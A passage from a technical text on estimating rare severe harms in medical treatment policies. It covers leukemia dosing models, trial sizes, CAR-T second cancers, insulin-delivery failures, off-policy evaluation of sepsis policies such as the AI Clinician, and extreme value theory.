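In *Information-theoretic multi-time-scale partially observable systems with inspiration from leukemia treatment*, Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2022) formulate the dosing problem for a 21-day cycle, with 14 days on 6-mercaptopurine and 7 days off. The patient's state has eight variables, three for the drug and its products in the body and five for white cells at different stages of maturity. The doctor measures only mature white cells and neutrophils, perhaps on days 0, 7 and 14. Another 13 constants, such as the rate at which the body eliminates the drug, are unknown and differ between patients. Chapman and colleagues prove that a best policy exists for a version of the problem that uses estimates of these constants, but the model is too complex to compute that policy in practice. They also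 assume that the noise follows a bell curve, partly because they don't know the real distributions.

As one possible cost at each moment, they suggest

(n − a)(n − b) − λu²

where n is the neutrophil count, a and b are the ends of the target range, u is the dose, and λ sets the reward for keeping the dose high. This satisfies the conditions of their theorem, but it would be a poor choice for a risk-averse controller. With a range of 0.5 to 2, the first part is 1 when the patient has no neutrophils at all, which is life-threatening, and also 1 when the count is 2.5, which is only slightly high. A count of 4 costs seven times as much as a count of zero. The worst outcomes by this measure would therefore be high counts, and minimizing CVaR would push the controller toward larger doses. *Model-based optimal AML consolidation treatment* (2019), which optimizes chemotherapy for another form of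 leukaemia, avoids this problem by heavily penalizing low white-cell counts.

As a more suitable measure, Chapman suggests dividing the number of healthy cells at the end of a cycle by the desired number and averaging this ratio over the worst 1 percent of cases. The children whom Jost and colleagues studied received maintenance therapy for an average of 459 days, the length of about 22 three-week cycles. The worst 1 percent of one child's cycles would be about a fifth of a cycle, so estimating this measure requires a model or data from other patients.

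### Why more blood samples would help so little

US rules on research give some idea of how much blood doctors could take. HHS (1998), the US health department, allows a quicker ethics review of minimal-risk studies that take blood from children or unhealthy adults at most twice a week. The total over eight weeks may not exceed 50 milliliters or 3 milliliters per kilogram of body weight, whichever is less. For healthy adults who weigh at least 110 pounds and aren't pregnant, the eight-week limit is 550 milliliters. A full ethics board can approve more. An advisory committee to HHS later recommended raising the 50 milliliters to 150 but keeping the 3 milliliters per kilogram, which would leave the limit unchanged for children under about 17 kilograms.

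The median weight of the children in the study by Jost and colleagues was 22 kilograms. Under the 1998 limits, a child of that weight could give 16 samples of about 3 milliliters each in eight weeks. *Pharmacokinetic–pharmacodynamic modeling of maintenance therapy for childhood acute lymphoblastic leukemia* (Gebhard, Lilienthal and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a Nordic study that took a neutrophil count about every two weeks, or four in eight weeks. Researchers could therefore collect four times as many samples without exceeding the limits.

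The extra samples would add little because counts from the same child resemble one another. White cells take 5 to 12 days to mature, so two counts taken three days apart largely reflect the same period of production in the marrow. Some children also have persistently low counts. If there are n counts in all, m per child, and r is the correlation between two counts from the same child, then for estimating how often counts are too low, they are worth about

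n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent counts. Jost and colleagues used 4,747 counts from 116 children, or about 41 per child. If r were only 0.1, these would be worth about 950 independent counts. Taking four times as many samples from each child would raise this to only 1,100, and no number of samples from the same children could raise it above 1,160.

The children also differ greatly in their sensitivity to the drug. Gebhard and colleagues estimated how strongly a given concentration of the drug's active product suppresses each child's marrow. Under the curve they fitted, this sensitivity varies 16-fold across the middle 95 percent of children. A safe record in one child is therefore weak evidence about the next, who may be several times as sensitive.

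Even one child's samples don't come from a fixed distribution. The child grows, and infections disturb the counts. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* notes that in long illnesses, the disease and the body's handling of a drug can also drift over months. The doctor also changes the dose in response to earlier counts, so a month of normal counts after a dose reduction doesn't show what would have happened at the original dose.

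Collecting data from more children takes time. *Prediction of leukocyte counts during paediatric acute lymphoblastic leukaemia maintenance therapy* reports about 210 new cases a year in the Nordic countries. A harm that affects one child in 1,000 would occur there about once in five years, and doctors would need 14 years of new patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once. Treatment changes over such a period. The Nordic countries, for example, had one protocol from 1992 and another from 2008.

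### Dosing models built from small groups of patients

In *Optimal Chemotherapy for Leukemia*, Jayachandran, Rundell and colleagues (2014) designed a controller that would adjust the dose of 6-mercaptopurine every 15 days. At each visit, it would use the latest measurements to predict how the patient would respond to different sequences of doses. It would choose the best sequence but prescribe only the first dose, then repeat the calculation at the next visit. Prediction matters because the drug damages immature cells in the marrow, and most of the damage has already happened by the time the blood count falls.

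The white-cell model is based on data from eight patients. Jayachandran and colleagues combined these patients' responses with seven sets of drug-metabolism values to create 56 virtual patients. The average and spread of the virtual patients' white-cell counts were similar to published results for 20 real patients, but the 56 provide no more evidence about unusual people than the small groups they were created from. A trait found in one person in 20 would be absent from a random group of eight about two times in three.

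Roughly one person in 300 has almost no activity of TPMT, an enzyme that helps break down 6-mercaptopurine, and can suffer life-threatening toxicity at an ordinary dose. A random group of eight people would include no such person 97 percent of the time. A simulation can include one deliberately, but only if researchers already know about the trait. Earlier research had identified TPMT, so Jayachandran and colleagues could simulate a patient with low TPMT activity, for whom the controller chose a dose 32 percent below the standard one.

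Larger samples don't necessarily contain much more information about extremes. Jost and colleagues excluded 1,150 of their 5,897 neutrophil counts, nearly a fifth, because blood tests suggested an infection within two weeks before or after. This is reasonable for isolating the drugs' effect, since infection also changes the count. But infection is the main danger of having too few neutrophils, so the model has no data from many of the weeks that matter most to a risk-averse controller. Of the 4,747 remaining counts, only 2 percent, or about 95, were below the toxicity threshold of 0.5.

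The resulting model reproduced each child's typical counts well but not the highs and lows, and Jost and colleagues say they never intended it to describe extremes. When they fitted it to only the first 70 percent of each child's counts, the average error for a typical child rose from 0.96 to 1.47 billion cells per liter, which is about three times the toxicity threshold. The model also implies that neutrophils take about 20 days to mature, whereas biological studies suggest 3.9 days, and using the realistic figure made the fit worse. There is therefore little reason to trust the model's predictions for doses or patients outside the data.

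Gebhard and colleagues used 9,808 counts from 452 children to compare that model with a new one that also included measurements of the drugs' products in red blood cells. They fitted both models to the first half of each child's record. The error for a typical child was almost the same, 0.80 for the older model and 0.79 for the new one. But the older model's errors varied more than twice as much between children, with more extreme errors.

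Other researchers have trained controllers by trial and error on simulated patients. De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025), in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, did this for polycythemia vera, a disease in which the marrow makes too many blood cells. Designers can run as many simulations as they like without hurting anyone, but the controller can learn to avoid only the harms that the patient model includes.

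A randomized trial could compare dosing policies directly. Jost and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult for maintenance therapy because the differences between policies are probably moderate, treatment is long, and the important outcomes appear late. A trial could also worsen results that are already good, since about 90 percent of children now survive.

### Harms that trials are too small to find

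Regulators approve drugs based on trials in groups of patients. ICH E1 (1994), the international guideline for drugs that treat non-life-threatening conditions long term, calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. Under the guideline, if none of the 100 has a serious reaction, that gives reasonable assurance that the one-year rate of such reactions is no higher than 3 percent, which follows from the rule of three.

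The table gives the chance that a trial will include no case of a harm, if everyone in it takes the drug.

| True frequency of the harm | No case among 1,500 | No case among 3,000 | Expected cases in a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost never | almost never | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 97% | 10 |

A trial of 3,000 patients will probably miss a harm that affects one in 10,000, even though the drug might later injure 100 of every million people who take it. The chance of detecting the harm is often even lower, because many trials give half the patients a placebo and exclude people with other serious illnesses, who may be at greater risk.

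Seeing a patient harmed doesn't show that a drug was the cause if the same thing also happens to people who don't take it. Suppose that 1 percent of patients have a heart attack each year and a drug raises this to 1.2 percent. In a one-year trial with 1,500 people in each group, researchers would expect 18 heart attacks with the drug and 15 without it, and that difference could easily be due to chance. They would need about 43,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Yet the drug would cause 2,000 extra heart attacks a year among a million users. A rare and unusual reaction, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young person, can be easier to recognize than an increase in a common disease that harms many more people.

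Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. For 71 of them, or 32 percent, a new safety problem led to action by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to withdrawal. There were 123 such events: 3 withdrawals, 61 additions of the FDA's most serious warning, and 59 safety announcements. A drug's first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. These results show that safety findings at approval are often incomplete. They don't measure the share of drugs with rare dangers, because some of the problems weren't rare and the count omits any harm that nobody noticed.

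### T-cell cancers after CAR-T therapy

One harm of CAR-T therapy, a treatment for leukaemia, emerged late. Doctors take a patient's T cells, a type of white blood cell, and laboratory staff use a virus to insert a gene that makes the cells attack the cancer. The patient then receives the altered cells. The virus can insert the gene at many places in a cell's DNA, and if the insertion disrupts a gene that controls growth, the cell could become cancerous.

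The FDA approved the first CAR-T product in August 2017, for children and young adults with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia that had resisted treatment or returned. The main trial treated 75 patients. In November 2023, the FDA announced that it was investigating reports of new T-cell cancers in treated patients, and in January 2024 it called for its most serious warning on these products. Verdun and Marks (2024), two FDA officials, wrote in *Secondary Cancers after Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy* that the agency had received 22 reports by the end of 2023, after more than 27,000 doses in the United States.

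That is about one report per 1,200 doses. At this rate, a trial of 75 patients has a 94 percent chance of including no cases, and a trial would need about 3,700 patients for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate, which accounts only for chance, runs from about one in 2,000 to one in 800.

The rate calculated from these reports may also be wrong. Doctors don't report every case, and some patients died of their original disease before a second cancer could appear, or were treated too recently for one to have developed. These gaps would make the rate too low. But many patients had already received chemotherapy, which can cause new cancers by itself, so the rate could also overstate the therapy's effect. Investigators had found the inserted gene in the cancer cells in three cases, which makes a causal link likely, but most of the others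 had not been tested for it. In 2024, European regulators reported reviewing 38 cases among about 42,500 patients. Laboratories had tested samples from half of the cases and found the inserted gene in seven.

The FDA still judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. Among patients whose leukaemia has resisted other treatment, far more than one in 1,200 die of it, so the risk of a second cancer barely changes the average outcome in the worst 1 percent of cases. The same risk would matter much more to patients with a milder disease. If they faced no other harm as serious, second cancers would make up about 8 percent of their worst 1 percent of outcomes.

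### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes can't make enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Many now use an automatic controller, which adjusts an insulin pump using glucose readings taken every five minutes by a sensor under the skin. The disturbances it must handle include meals, exercise and sensor errors. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness, and too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The controller receives 288 readings a day, compared with one neutrophil count every two weeks for the Nordic children, but severe events are so rare that one user's record isn't enough to estimate how likely they are.

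Developers once tested such controllers on animals before trying them on people. In January 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the Universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for the animal trials. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev et al., 2009) describes the simulator's 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its developers built the model of digestion and insulin from measurements of 204 people without diabetes, then adapted the model to type 1 diabetes. They checked that the simulator reproduced how much a unit of insulin lowers blood sugar in different adults, the glucose records of children with diabetes, and experiments in which doctors deliberately lowered adults' blood sugar.

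The simulator was a sensible replacement for animals, whose metabolism differs from a human's, and it let developers discard bad controllers quickly. But its developers had to revise it in 2013, after new studies showed that insulin acts differently when blood sugar is low, the range that matters most for severe harm. In a later test, the revised simulator matched the glucose records of 24 patients after 96 meals. That result supports using the simulator for ordinary meals under medical supervision, but it is weak evidence about a user who falls ill, drinks alcohol or has a failing pump.

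Developers still had to test their systems on people before approval. In the main trial of Medtronic's MiniMed 670G (Bergenstal et al., 2016), 124 people used the system for 12,389 days in total, or 34 patient-years, without a severe low or ketoacidosis. The 95 percent upper limit for each is therefore about 9 per 100 patient-years. In a trial of Tandem's Control-IQ (Brown et al., 2019), 112 people used the controller for six months. None had a severe low, which gives an upper limit of about 5 per 100 patient-years. One had ketoacidosis after the part that carries insulin into the body failed. Both trials showed better control of everyday blood sugar, but neither was large enough to rule out tens of thousands of severe lows a year among a million users.

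Some failures appeared only when many people used the devices. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that repeatedly crashed and restarted, which drained the pump's battery and could cause the pump to shut down and stop delivering insulin. The company had received 224 reports of injuries by mid-April. In 2025, it warned that a speaker fault, with 59 reported injuries, could also stop insulin delivery in some pumps.

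In November 2025, Abbott warned that about 3 million of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors in the United States might give false low readings over long periods. It had received 736 reports of severe events worldwide and seven reports of deaths that might be connected. If a sensor reads too low, an automatic controller will reduce insulin when the patient may need more, and users who choose their own doses can make the same mistake. Abbott traced the problem to one production line. A simulator that adds a small random error to each reading would not reproduce this failure, because the error lasts for days and affects many patients' sensors at once.

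### Why importance sampling can't be used on patients

An engineer can use importance sampling freely on virtual patients, by simulating more missed meals, faulty sensors or unusually sensitive people. A doctor treating real patients can't change some disturbances, such as inherited enzyme activity. Changing others, for instance by giving a higher dose or delaying a blood test, would make harm to patients more likely.

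Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed, but not necessarily the number of failures. In the earlier example with a threshold of 4, about 100 of the 3.2 million plain Monte Carlo draws failed, compared with about 225 of the 450 importance-sampling draws. The extra failures do no harm in a simulator, but if each draw were a patient, importance sampling would injure more than twice as many people. It would also cause those injuries deliberately, whereas the 100 would have occurred during ordinary treatment.

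Children and others who can't consent have further protection. Ethical and legal standards generally prohibit research on them that offers no prospect of benefit, unless the risk and burden are minimal. A study designed to provoke severe toxicity couldn't meet that condition.

Doctors do sometimes provoke limited harm in adults who consent. To test the insulin simulator, for example, they lowered patients' blood sugar, and they could stop the fall by giving glucose. Early trials of cancer drugs raise the dose from one small group of patients to the next until serious side effects become too frequent. As with accelerated testing, researchers then need a theory to estimate the rate of severe harm at a standard dose from the effects of a high dose or from a mild, reversible episode.

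### Partial substitutes

Researchers can enroll more patients who are already at high risk and need the treatment anyway, which doesn't make anyone's treatment more dangerous. Suppose that 5 percent of patients have a one-in-100 risk of a harm, and the rest have a one-in-10,000 risk. An ordinary trial of 3,000 patients would have about 1.8 cases on average. If half the patients enrolled were high-risk, it would have about 15. To estimate the rate among all patients, researchers would give each high-risk patient a weight of 0.1 and each of the others a weight of 1.9. The estimate's relative error would fall from 75 to 47 percent, as it would if an ordinary trial were made 2.6 times larger.

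The improvement is modest because the few cases among ordinary patients have large weights. Researchers also have to know the risk factor in advance, and that knowledge can make the trial unethical. They couldn't have selected patients with low TPMT activity before anyone understood the enzyme. Now that doctors know to give those patients less 6-mercaptopurine, a trial can't enroll them at the standard dose just to measure how often it harms them.

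Pooling several trials provides more patients without exposing anyone to extra risk. But the two studies of childhood leukaemia by Jost and colleagues and Gebhard and colleagues together had only 568 children. If none of them had suffered a particular harm, the upper limit on its frequency would still be about one in 190. The standard starting dose of 6-mercaptopurine also differed, at 50 milligrams per square metre of body surface in one study and 75 in the other, so pooling them would give an average risk that might not apply to either dose. And if every trial excludes the same vulnerable patients, pooling can't show how the treatment would affect them.

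Monitoring after approval covers far more people, including those whom trials excluded. For CAR-T therapy, the FDA requires manufacturers to follow patients for 15 years and advises lifelong monitoring for new cancers. But monitoring detects a harm only after it has injured people. Voluntary reports also depend on a doctor suspecting the treatment, and doctors are more likely to suspect it after an unusual T-cell cancer than after an ordinary heart attack. Analysts can reduce that bias by searching complete medical records, but the reasons doctors chose a treatment may also affect the outcome.

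## Estimates from reweighted patient records

Hospitals hold records of far more patients than any trial enrolls. Doctors treated these patients by their own judgment, but some patients happened to receive the doses that a new policy would have recommended, so their outcomes are evidence about that policy. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate how patients would have fared under the new policy, without putting anyone at risk. Much of the research concerns sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure.

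### The weight of a patient's record

Let s be a patient's recorded condition at some decision and a the dose the doctor chose. Doctors choose a in that condition with probability μ(a|s), and the new policy would choose it with probability π(a|s). The probability of a whole course of treatment is the product of the probabilities of each dose and of each response by the patient. If a patient responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it, the responses cancel when the analyst divides the course's probability under the new policy by its probability under the doctors:

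weight = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂) × ... × π(a_T|s_T)/μ(a_T|s_T)

The analyst multiplies each patient's outcome by this weight and averages the results. This is the importance-sampling formula, with past practice as a proposal distribution that the analyst can't change. Past practice tends to be a poor proposal distribution for studying harm, because doctors avoid doses they expect to be harmful.

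Suppose treatment involves 20 decisions. At each one, the new policy recommends a single dose, which doctors chose 80 percent of the time. Only 0.8²⁰, or 1.15 percent, of patients received the recommended dose every time. Each of them gets a weight of 87, and everyone else gets a weight of zero.

| Doctors' agreement with the policy at each decision | Patients in 10,000 who followed all 20 recommendations | Expected cases among them of a one-in-1,000 harm |
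|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,585 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 1,216 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 115 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

With 80 percent agreement, there is an 89 percent chance that none of the 115 patients suffered the harm. If none did, the analyst estimates its rate as zero, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.6 percent, 26 times the true rate. If one patient suffered it, the estimate is about 0.9 percent, nearly nine times the true rate. The analyst would need 8.7 million records to expect 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate with an error of 10 percent.

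### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) developed a policy from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations, one of which was to be chosen every four hours for up to 72 hours. Using 80 percent of the admissions, they counted how often each combination led from one state to another and calculated the policy with the best expected survival. They repeated this 500 times with different groupings of the data, kept the policy whose estimated performance on the remaining admissions had the highest lower confidence limit, and tested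 it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

If a policy recommends a single dose at each decision, any patient whose treatment departed from it even once gets zero weight. Komorowski and colleagues modified their policy to choose the recommended dose 99 percent of the time and some other dose 1 percent of the time. This keeps more patients in the calculation but adds little information. In the 20-decision example, if doctors had only one alternative to the recommended dose at each decision, a patient whose treatment departed from the policy once would count for about a twenty-fifth as much as one whose treatment never did. The effective sample size would rise only from 115 to about 170.

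Survival scored 100 and death −100, and both scores shrank by 1 percent for each additional four-hour step before the outcome. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. A patient who survived the full 18 steps scored 84.3, so an estimate of 84.5 means that almost nobody would have died under the AI policy, although 16.4 percent of these patients died in hospital. With that death rate, the same arithmetic gives 56.6 for the doctors, close to the reported value. An improvement that large is hard to believe, and it is more likely that nearly all the weight fell on patients who survived.

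Three of the same researchers had co-written a warning about this kind of estimate earlier that year. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used records of 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database, also with 750 states and 25 dose combinations. They learned a policy from four-fifths of the patients and tested it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 of those had a weight above zero, compared with 167 for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice. Even if none of the 25 had suffered a particular harm, its rate could still have been as high as 11 percent.

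The matching patients also had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients, because a short course offers fewer chances to depart from the policy. Estimates that averaged the raw weighted outcomes were wrong by many orders of magnitude on a scale from −100 to 100. Dividing by the total weight, as Komorowski and colleagues did, kept the estimates within a believable range, but one such method ranked never giving either treatment as the best policy. The estimate for that policy used only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

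Jeter and colleagues raised the same problem with the AI Clinician in 2019, pointing out that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug estimate used only the healthiest patients. The AI recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave, so they argued that this bias could not explain its score. This is a fair answer to that objection, but a policy that treats heavily can also match only a few unusual patients. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended dose. That is reasonable support for a single decision, but if 5 percent of patients match at each of four decisions, only one in 160,000 matches at all four.

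### Effective sample sizes in 2026

Larger datasets and newer algorithms haven't removed the problem. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed sepsis doses that doctors might give, and a second model picked the one with the best predicted outcome. The estimated gain over the doctors was 0.214 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95 percent interval of 0.091 to 0.300. The test set had 500 patients, but reweighting reduced the effective sample size to 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight.

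Pei and colleagues report these figures openly and show that the difficulty is general. A simple network trained only to imitate doctors had an effective sample size of 2.46, because small differences from the doctors' estimated behavior multiply over a patient's stay. They also cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues that had an effective sample size of 3.33 from 2,531 admissions.

The effective sample size can be small even when courses of treatment are short. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Each patient had two treatment decisions, with six options for preventing further blood clots. The effective sample size was 0.21 percent of the total, or about 94 patients. Doctors gave the most common option to 59 percent of patients and the rarest to 1.7 percent. If those proportions held for every patient, someone who received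 the rarest option twice would have a weight of about 3,500 under a policy that always recommended it.

### Reasons that the records leave out

The weights are correct only if the recorded condition includes everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Any such factor that is missing is a *confounder*. For example, a doctor may see that a patient looks worse than the measurements suggest and give more of a drug. If the patient then dies, the records make the drug look dangerous.

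Confounding can also hide a harm. Suppose that half the patients in the 20-decision example are frailer than their records show. Doctors follow the new policy's recommendation 75 percent of the time for frail patients and 85 percent of the time for the others. The analyst can't tell the two groups apart, so uses 80 percent for everyone. Patients who aren't frail are then 12 times as likely as frail patients to have all 20 decisions match the policy, so frail patients make up less than 8 percent of the matching group. If the policy would harm one frail patient in 500 and nobody else, its true rate of harm is one in 1,000. As records are added, the estimate instead tends towards one in 6,600, and the analyst becomes more confident in it.

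The OVISS study of 2025 trained a model on records to decide when patients in septic shock should start vasopressin, another drug that raises blood pressure. According to *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, the study covered more than 14,000 patients and estimated that following the model would multiply the odds of death by 0.81, with a 95 percent interval of 0.73 to 0.91. The E-value, a measure the guide explains, is about 1.46 for this result. This means that an unrecorded factor could account for the whole benefit if it were 1.46 times as common among patients treated one way and raised the risk of death by the same ratio. How ill a patient looks to an experienced doctor could plausibly be such a factor.

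A high E-value isn't enough either, as Rhee's stroke study shows. Rather than rely on the weights, Rhee used *fitted Q evaluation*, which trains a model to predict the outcome of following a policy from each state. The first estimate of the gain over the doctors was 0.0069. Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised it to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of 18. But the main outcome was disability after three months, which depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. To adjust for this, Rhee predicted each patient's disability and early deterioration from information recorded before treatment and scored only the difference from the prediction. The gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance. The adjustment might remove some real benefit, but Rhee puts that at no more than about 27 percent, and the estimate fell by 75 percent.

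Even without confounders, the analyst has to estimate μ, because doctors don't record the probability of each choice. If doctors choose a dose 80 percent of the time and the analyst's model estimates 75 percent, repeating this error over 20 decisions multiplies a weight by 3.6. Dividing by the total weight cancels an error that is the same for every patient, but not one that varies with the patient's condition. Komorowski and colleagues tested the sensitivity of their result by estimating the doctors' behavior from 500 different groupings of the data. The AI policy's lower confidence limit exceeded the doctors' upper limit in only 66 percent of the groupings.

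### Doses that doctors never gave

If doctors never gave a particular dose to patients in a particular condition, μ is zero and the weight is undefined. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) calls this a positivity violation and describes any estimate that involves such a condition as unreliable. The records contain no outcomes to reweight for that combination, so the result depends on the analyst's assumptions.

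*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) shows how much a policy's score can depend on what is assumed about doses with too little data. It examines ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from the Boston records in which researchers can calculate the value of any policy exactly. By default, the simulator gives such a dose the average effect of the doses that have enough data. Under this rule, choosing doses at random scores 0.780, about the same as the doctors' 0.782. If such a dose instead ends the patient's course at once, the random policy scores 0.008 and the doctors 0.416. Researchers can't tell from the records which rule is closer to the truth.

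An algorithm that searches for the best policy tends to choose actions that fall in these gaps. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treated those patients aggressively, and many died anyway. The algorithm had almost no data on leaving them untreated, so it rated that option above treatments with known poor results. Reweighting may fail to expose the mistake. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that when a policy of never treating critical patients is evaluated, the critical patients who died under treatment would get almost no weight, so the policy could score very well.

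Running a policy silently beside doctors can't show what its doses would have done when the doctors chose differently, because the patients get the doctors' doses. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* is a registered observational study of this kind. Such a study can measure how often the system and the doctors disagree, using the data available at the bedside at the time.

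### Ways to steady the weights

*Per-decision weights* multiply each outcome only by the ratios up to the time it occurred, since later decisions can't have affected it. In the 20-decision example, 3,277 of 10,000 patients still match after five decisions, so the analyst can estimate early harms much more precisely than late ones. *EHR-MPC* (2026) applies per-decision weights to an organ-failure score that changes throughout a patient's stay. The weights help much less when the only outcome is survival at the end, as in the AI Clinician.

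*EHR-MPC* clips the ratios, capping each at 10 so that a single unusual decision can't dominate, although the product of 20 capped ratios could still reach 10²⁰. Clipping reduces the spread of the estimates but introduces bias. It reduces the weight of patients whose treatment was rare among doctors and common under the new policy, and these patients are the best evidence of any new harm the policy would cause. In the 20-decision example, capping the whole weight at 10 would reduce it from 87, and the average estimate of the harm would then be about a ninth of the true rate. Rescaling the weights would correct the estimate in this example, because all the matching patients have the same weight, but not in one where the cap affects some patients more than others. Pei and colleagues kept every ratio between 1/20 and 20, and 47 percent of their ratios hit one of these limits.

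*Doubly robust estimators* combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. The model gives a first estimate for every patient, and the weighted records correct its average error. With enough data, the result is right if either the weights or the predictions are right. With little data, the correction can be mostly noise. In Pei and colleagues' study, the prediction model alone valued the new policy at 0.685, and the weighted correction raised this to 0.881. The correction of 0.196 is nearly as large as the claimed gain of 0.214, and it comes from the equivalent of two patients. Pei and colleagues treat agreement between the two estimates as reassuring, but acknowledge that both use the same predictions. For a random policy, the two estimates were 0.395 and −1.498, and the second is outside the possible range.

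When the harm is rare, this method depends even more on the model. If the training records contain no cases, a flexible model will predict a risk near zero. The few patients with large weights will usually not have had the harm either, so the correction will also be near zero and the policy will look safe.

The most dependable remedy is to evaluate only policies close to past practice, as Gottesman and colleagues recommend. Suppose doctors choose between drug A and drug B at each of 20 decisions and give drug A 80 percent of the time. With 10,000 patients, a policy that gives drug A 90 percent of the time has an effective sample size of about 3,000, compared with 115 for a policy that always gives it. But this approach limits the analyst to evaluating small changes, and even 3,000 patients would include only about three cases of a one-in-1,000 harm.

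Pei and colleagues used this remedy at a second hospital, in Beijing, with 571 patients. They mixed each policy with the local doctors' estimated behavior until the weights were reasonably even. The estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the mixed policy may have been no better than the doctors. The patients and treatment choices differed from those in Boston, so the mixing may not explain all of the difference in results between the two hospitals. The estimate also applies only to the mixed policy, and if the original policy tends to choose a dangerous treatment, the mixed policy chooses it less often.

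*Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review of research on heart pumps, advises that a policy make no recommendation where past practice provides no support, and that researchers report the effective sample size with every estimate. The review says nobody has tested these rules for heart pumps, but they would at least let a doctor see when an estimated gain depends on the records of only two patients.

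### Tail measures from records

Most of this research estimates averages, but a risk-averse designer needs estimates of the tail. The weighted formula for CVaR also works here, with patients' weights replacing those from a chosen proposal. For problems with a single decision, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) take a more general approach in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*. They use the weighted records to estimate the new policy's whole distribution of outcomes, then calculate CVaR and other risk measures from it. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

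Even at that rate, estimates of rare harm can be very inaccurate. With 10,000 equally weighted records, the estimated probability of exceeding a given cost can easily be off by 0.01 somewhere in the distribution. If costs range from 0 to M, an error of that size can change the CVaR by up to 0.01M/α, which at α = 0.01 is M, the entire range. Unequal weights make the error larger, and for a sequence of decisions each weight is again a product of ratios.

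Tests of related methods provide little evidence about rare harm to patients. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) estimates a limit on CVaR from data gathered under other policies, but its tests used robots and counted how often they broke a safety constraint. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) estimates distributions of outcomes and includes a test on the Boston sepsis records. However, that test compares four dosing policies by their estimated value, which is an average. In the 20-decision example, the worst 1 percent of the 115 matching patients is about one person.

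## Extrapolation from milder events and expert knowledge

A city may have no record of a flood that overwhelmed its sewers, but it will have records of many wet days. If severe floods follow the same pattern as moderate ones, an engineer can extend that pattern beyond the data to estimate how often severe floods happen.

### Extreme value theory

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. One of its main results concerns excesses, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold s. As s rises, the distribution of the excesses approaches a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

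P(Z > s + y, given Z > s) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes the exponential curve e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends σ/|ξ| above the threshold. Multiplying the formula by the fraction of costs above s gives the probability of exceeding any higher level, even one that no run has reached.

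Arsenault, Wang and Chapman (2022), in *Toward Scalable Risk Analysis for Stochastic Systems Using Extreme Value Theory*, set out the conditions. The costs must be independent draws from one distribution. As m grows, the distribution of the largest of m costs, suitably shifted and rescaled, must approach a fixed distribution that is not concentrated at a single value. The normal, exponential, uniform and Pareto distributions all qualify, as do most others in textbooks. Policy B from the earlier example, which costs either 9 or 1,009, does not qualify because its highest cost in a large sample is almost always exactly 1,009.

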